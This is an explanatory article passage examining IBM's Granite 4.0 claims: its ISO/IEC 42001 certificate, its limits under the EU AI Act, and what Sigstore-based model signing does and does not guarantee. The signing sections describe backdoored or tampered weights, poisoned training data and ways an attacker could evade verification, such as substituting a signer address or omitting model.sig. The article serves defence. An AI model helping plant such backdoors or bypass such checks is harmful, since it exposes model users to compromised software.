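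The claim about model families is harder to judge. CQC's announcement does not mention Qwen, so the certificate may cover only Alibaba's cloud services. AI21 does name Jamba, and says it was part of a certified management system before Granite was. Jamba 1.5 has a more restrictive licence than Granite, but that is a poor reason to dismiss AI21's case, because the first Jamba model was available under the same licence as Granite. The lack of a named accredited auditor is a better reason, though it does not prove IBM right.

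IBM's claim is true in a narrow sense. Of the three certificate holders, only IBM describes its certificate as specifically covering the management system for a family of open language models. IBM chose that scope, and a wider one such as AI21's would be at least as useful to a buyer.

AI21 had also made a doubtful claim, that it was the first "AI-building company" with the certificate. It argued that earlier certificates had gone to companies that only use AI, but Alibaba, one of the earlier holders, also builds it. Almost any early holder can claim to be first in some category. Schellman's head, Avani Desai, used the safer wording "one of the first". Schellman was well placed to know, since it also certified some of IBM's competitors.

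One of them was Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and doesn't release their parameters. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January 2025, nine months before the Granite 4.0 launch, with the same auditor and accreditation body as IBM. CEPA also lists Amazon's cloud division AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and OpenAI among the holders, and notes that the large technology companies' certificates cover parts of their AI operations. By late 2026, the certificate therefore does little to distinguish IBM from its largest competitors, and a buyer comparing them would have to look at the scope of each company's certificate.

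### The certificate and the EU AI Act

The certificate only indirectly helps companies in regulated industries, which IBM names as customers for Granite, comply with the European Union's AI Act. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or law enforcement, to have a quality management system. If a provider follows a harmonised European standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary (a "presumption of conformity").

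A standard has this effect only after the European Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, which the Commission has not done for ISO/IEC 42001. The first standard to qualify under the Act was EN 18286, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) confirmed its publication on 30 July and called it harmonised, although it did not yet have this legal effect. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its application under the Act to 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal.

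The two standards also cover different things. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286*, a presentation for the British certification body BSI, compared ISO/IEC 42001 with the requirements of Article 17:

| Article 17 requires | ISO/IEC 42001 offers |
|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | No equivalent |
| Design checks and tests for each AI system | Requirements for the general process, with selectable controls |
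| Procedures for managing data | Selectable controls |
| Monitoring of each system after it goes on the market | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reports of serious incidents | No equivalent |
| Communication with authorities | No equivalent |

The pattern reflects the standards' different purposes. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to govern its AI responsibly, while EN 18286 requires a provider to ensure that each of its AI systems complies with the Act. Naderi and colleagues found a large overlap in management responsibilities, planning, staff competence and internal review, so a company with an ISO 42001 certificate has already done some of the work but still has to produce the evidence for each system. BSI sells training and audits for such standards and gains from customers who want both, but the gaps in the table are specific enough for a company to check against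 the Act.

Even EN 18286 would not give IBM a presumption of conformity for Granite as a model. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). It refers developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not create the presumption.

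A company that builds a recruitment tool on Granite and sells it in the EU would be the provider of a high-risk system. It would need its own quality management system, regardless of IBM's certificate. The rules for such tools apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

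## What the signature on a checkpoint proves

IBM digitally signed each Granite 4.0 checkpoint. A valid signature shows that the files come from IBM and haven't been changed since IBM signed them, as long as IBM's signing account is secure. It is not evidence that the model is safe or that its training data was sound. Signing models was new for IBM, but NVIDIA had started doing it about half a year earlier.

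### Why downloads need checking

Most users of an open-weight model download it from a host such as Hugging Face. An attacker who breaks into the developer's account there can replace the files, and an impostor can upload something else under a similar name. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, noted that such hosts did not show whether an uploaded model matched the one its developer had trained.

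Tampering is hard to notice because nobody can look at a model's billions of parameters and tell what it will do. Google (2025) warns of small changes to the parameters, backdoors (hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger) and model files that run an attacker's code when opened.

Vulnerable models reach users, though most do not spread far. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable. Only 0.8% had served as the base for another model, but 3.9% appeared in Spaces, the web applications that Hugging Face hosts, and 1,239 Spaces referred to at least one. Signatures would help only where someone other than the publisher had introduced the problem, because a publisher can also sign a vulnerable model.

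### Hashes, signatures and manifests

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. But a hash does not show who published the file, because an attacker who replaces a file on a website can also replace the hash next to it.

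A digital signature uses a pair of linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute the signature from the data. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the signature matches the data. A signature that passes this check must have been made with the private key.

The checkpoint of Granite 4.1 8B has its parameters in four files of 2.8 to 5 GB each, and its tokenizer and settings in several more. If a developer signed every file separately, someone could combine genuine files that do not belong together, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. IBM uses OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which covers all the files with one signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published this format in June 2025. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing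 (OMS) Specification*, describe it, signing works like this:

1. The software computes a hash of every file.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them in a separate file, in IBM's case model.sig.

To verify a model, the user's software first checks the signature on the manifest. It then recomputes the hash of each file on disk and compares it with the one in the manifest. Verification succeeds only if every hash matches, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group.

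### Signing without a permanent key

A company that signs with a permanent private key has to keep it secret for years, because a thief could use it to sign malicious files in the company's name. IBM signed Granite 4.0 with Sigstore, a set of free tools and services that avoids this problem. The signer logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or a company's own login service, and receives a digital token as proof of identity. The signer's computer then creates a new key pair. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the signer's identity. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, and the private key is useless after that.

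Sigstore also records the signature and certificate in a public append-only log, so nobody can change or delete earlier entries unnoticed. The log entry shows that the signer used the key while the certificate was valid, so users can still verify the model years later. A company can search the log for signatures in its name that it did not make.

### IBM's procedure

To verify a Granite model, a user downloads the whole repository, installs the OpenSSF tool and runs a command from IBM's documentation. The command specifies the signature file and the only accepted signer, Granite.Preview@ibm.com, who must have logged in through IBM's own identity provider. Verification fails if any file has been added, removed or changed, except for the data of Git, the program that tracks changes to the repository.

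In its documentation, IBM calls model signing "an experimental feature" and warns that updates may break the procedure. The text specifies version 1.0.1 of the tool, but the command installs version 1.1.1.

IBM kept signing checkpoints after Granite 4.0. The *granite-4.1-8b* repository has an 11.1 kB model.sig alongside 17.6 GB of other files. IBM evidently signs Granite 4.2 too, since its trust page gives the Sigstore command for "Granite 4.2 models and earlier".

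On the same page, IBM says it will use a different method for Granite 5.0, which was not yet among its collections on Hugging Face on 1 December 2026. The new signatures will use a conventional certificate that traces back to DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority. DigiCert serves many other customers, so users must also compare the certificate fingerprints (hashes) that the tool displays with three that IBM has published. According to Red Hat's description of the format, such signatures include the certificates but have no entry in Sigstore's log. IBM would then lose an easy way to discover that someone else had signed a model in its name.

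### What verification catches

Verification detects a change to even one weight file, because the file's hash no longer matches the manifest. If an attacker also edits the manifest, the signature no longer matches it. In a demonstration, Red Hat signed a small Granite 3.2 model and then deleted its settings file, and verification failed.

If an attacker replaces the whole repository and signs the new files, detection depends on the identity check. The attacker's files match the attacker's manifest, and anyone can obtain a valid Sigstore signature. IBM's command rejects the files because the signer is not Granite.Preview@ibm.com. But a user who copies a command from the attacker's page, with the attacker's address in it, will see a success message. The expected address therefore has to come from IBM's own website. The attacker could also leave out model.sig, and a user who did not expect a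 signature would not notice.

A quantised copy, which stores the parameters with fewer bits to save memory, fails verification even if its maker was honest, and so does a fine-tuned copy. Both have changed weight files, and users cannot tell from IBM's signature whether the changes were harmless. This affects many people who run models on their own computers. Hugging Face's *granite 4.2 8b GGUF*, a third party's conversion of the 8B model, includes a version that takes up 5.54 GB instead of the original 17.59 GB. CoSAI recommends that whoever modifies a model sign the result, so that users can decide whether they trust that person. According to IBM's *gguf*, IBM also makes its own quantised versions and keeps them in separate repositories.

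An old checkpoint with a valid signature still passes verification, so a host could keep serving one with a known flaw after IBM had replaced it, and the user would see no warning. IBM's verification command specifies the signer but not the model or version, so an older Granite model under a newer name would also pass. Users can guard against this by checking the date of the signature or by comparing the files with those in IBM's current repository.

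Verification would also succeed for a model that IBM had trained on poisoned data, which an attacker plants to change the model's behaviour, because the files would still be the ones IBM signed. Google says its guarantee assumes that the training infrastructure is trustworthy. Verification also can't detect changes that an insider makes after training but before signing, which is why CoSAI advises developers to sign as early as possible and again at publication.

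Someone who gained access to IBM's signing account could produce signatures that pass the check until the theft was noticed, because Sigstore treats a valid login token as sufficient proof of identity, according to its *Security model*. IBM could discover the theft from the public log, but only if it monitored the log. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work on a tool that alerts owners to new signatures in their name. Once IBM noticed, users would have to stop accepting the account, which is the first step in *Don’t Panic*, Sigstore's guide to such incidents. Because IBM uses one address for all the models its command covers, blocking that address would reject genuine Granite signatures along with forged ones, unless users also checked when each signature was made.

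The signature does not protect users who never check it. Hugging Face's sample code for Granite 4.1 8B downloads and loads the model without verifying the signature. Companies can automate the check. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that does this for models running on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many servers.

### Who checks signatures

There is no public count of how many users verify Granite's signatures. Sigstore's log records who signs, but users verify on their own machines. IBM has reported more than 30 million Granite downloads without saying how many users checked the signatures.

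There is somewhat more evidence about hosts. In 2025, Google's security team and Kaggle, Google's model host, built a prototype that signs each model when its author uploads it, verifies the signature and displays the result. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) calls this an experiment. NVIDIA marks signed models in its NGC catalogue with a badge. Hugging Face lists model.sig like any other file. The word "verified" at the top of the file list comes from a separate system for signing commits (individual changes to a repository).

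That older system had a poor record. In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) found that only 20.2% of signatures on Hugging Face were sound, compared with all of those on Docker Hub, which had dedicated signing tools. They also found that a host's rules strongly affected how many developers signed, while news of cyberattacks had no effect. The study didn't measure whether users checked signatures, but it suggests that mainly specialists will continue to use model signatures unless hosts build them in.

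### Signatures and best practice

Soule and Bergmann's statement that the certificate and signatures confirm adherence to best practices is too broad. Signing is a recommended security practice, and the signatures show that IBM follows it, but they are not evidence of how IBM governs its work or what data it used. The certificate concerns governance, but it does not cover the signatures. In the announcement of the certificate, Gauthier and Leist listed digital signing among the measures that go "beyond certification requirements".

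CoSAI distinguishes three levels of maturity in model signing. The lowest ties the files to their creator, the second links a model to the models and data it came from, and the third adds signed statements about how the developer made and tested it. IBM's signatures, as IBM describes them, are at the lowest level.

IBM has begun to supply some of the missing information separately. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* announced descriptions of the Granite 4.0 models and their datasets in JSON, a format that software can read. IBM considers them a first step towards an AI bill of materials, a standardised record of what went into a model. A company could use such records to automatically reject any model trained on data with an unsuitable licence, or to find out which of its models were affected if a dataset turned out to be poisoned.

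A full bill of materials would cover models, datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance. Rakesh Jain, who manages the data platform behind Granite, said that most of the necessary information already exists but that IBM still has to convert it. Signing the complete record would prove that IBM had made the statements in it and prevent IBM from quietly changing them later, but because the record would be IBM's own account, an outsider would need other evidence that the statements were true.

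### Was signing a "novel practice"?

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It started at least six months before Granite 4.0 and used the same OMS format. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the format, also reported that NVIDIA was signing its models when the specification came out in June.

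Signing was therefore new only for IBM in October 2025. Elsewhere in the launch post, Soule and Bergmann more accurately call it "our new practice". They claimed to be first only with the certificate, but the two claims were easy to confuse. Crouse reported that, according to IBM, the models were the first in the world to be both certified and cryptographically signed.

IBM has some claim to credit for the practice. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues thank contributors from IBM and other companies for their work on the format, and the CoSAI paper lists two IBM employees as contributors. That paper also describes NVIDIA's signing since March. The coalition approved it on 29 September 2025, three days before IBM called the practice novel.
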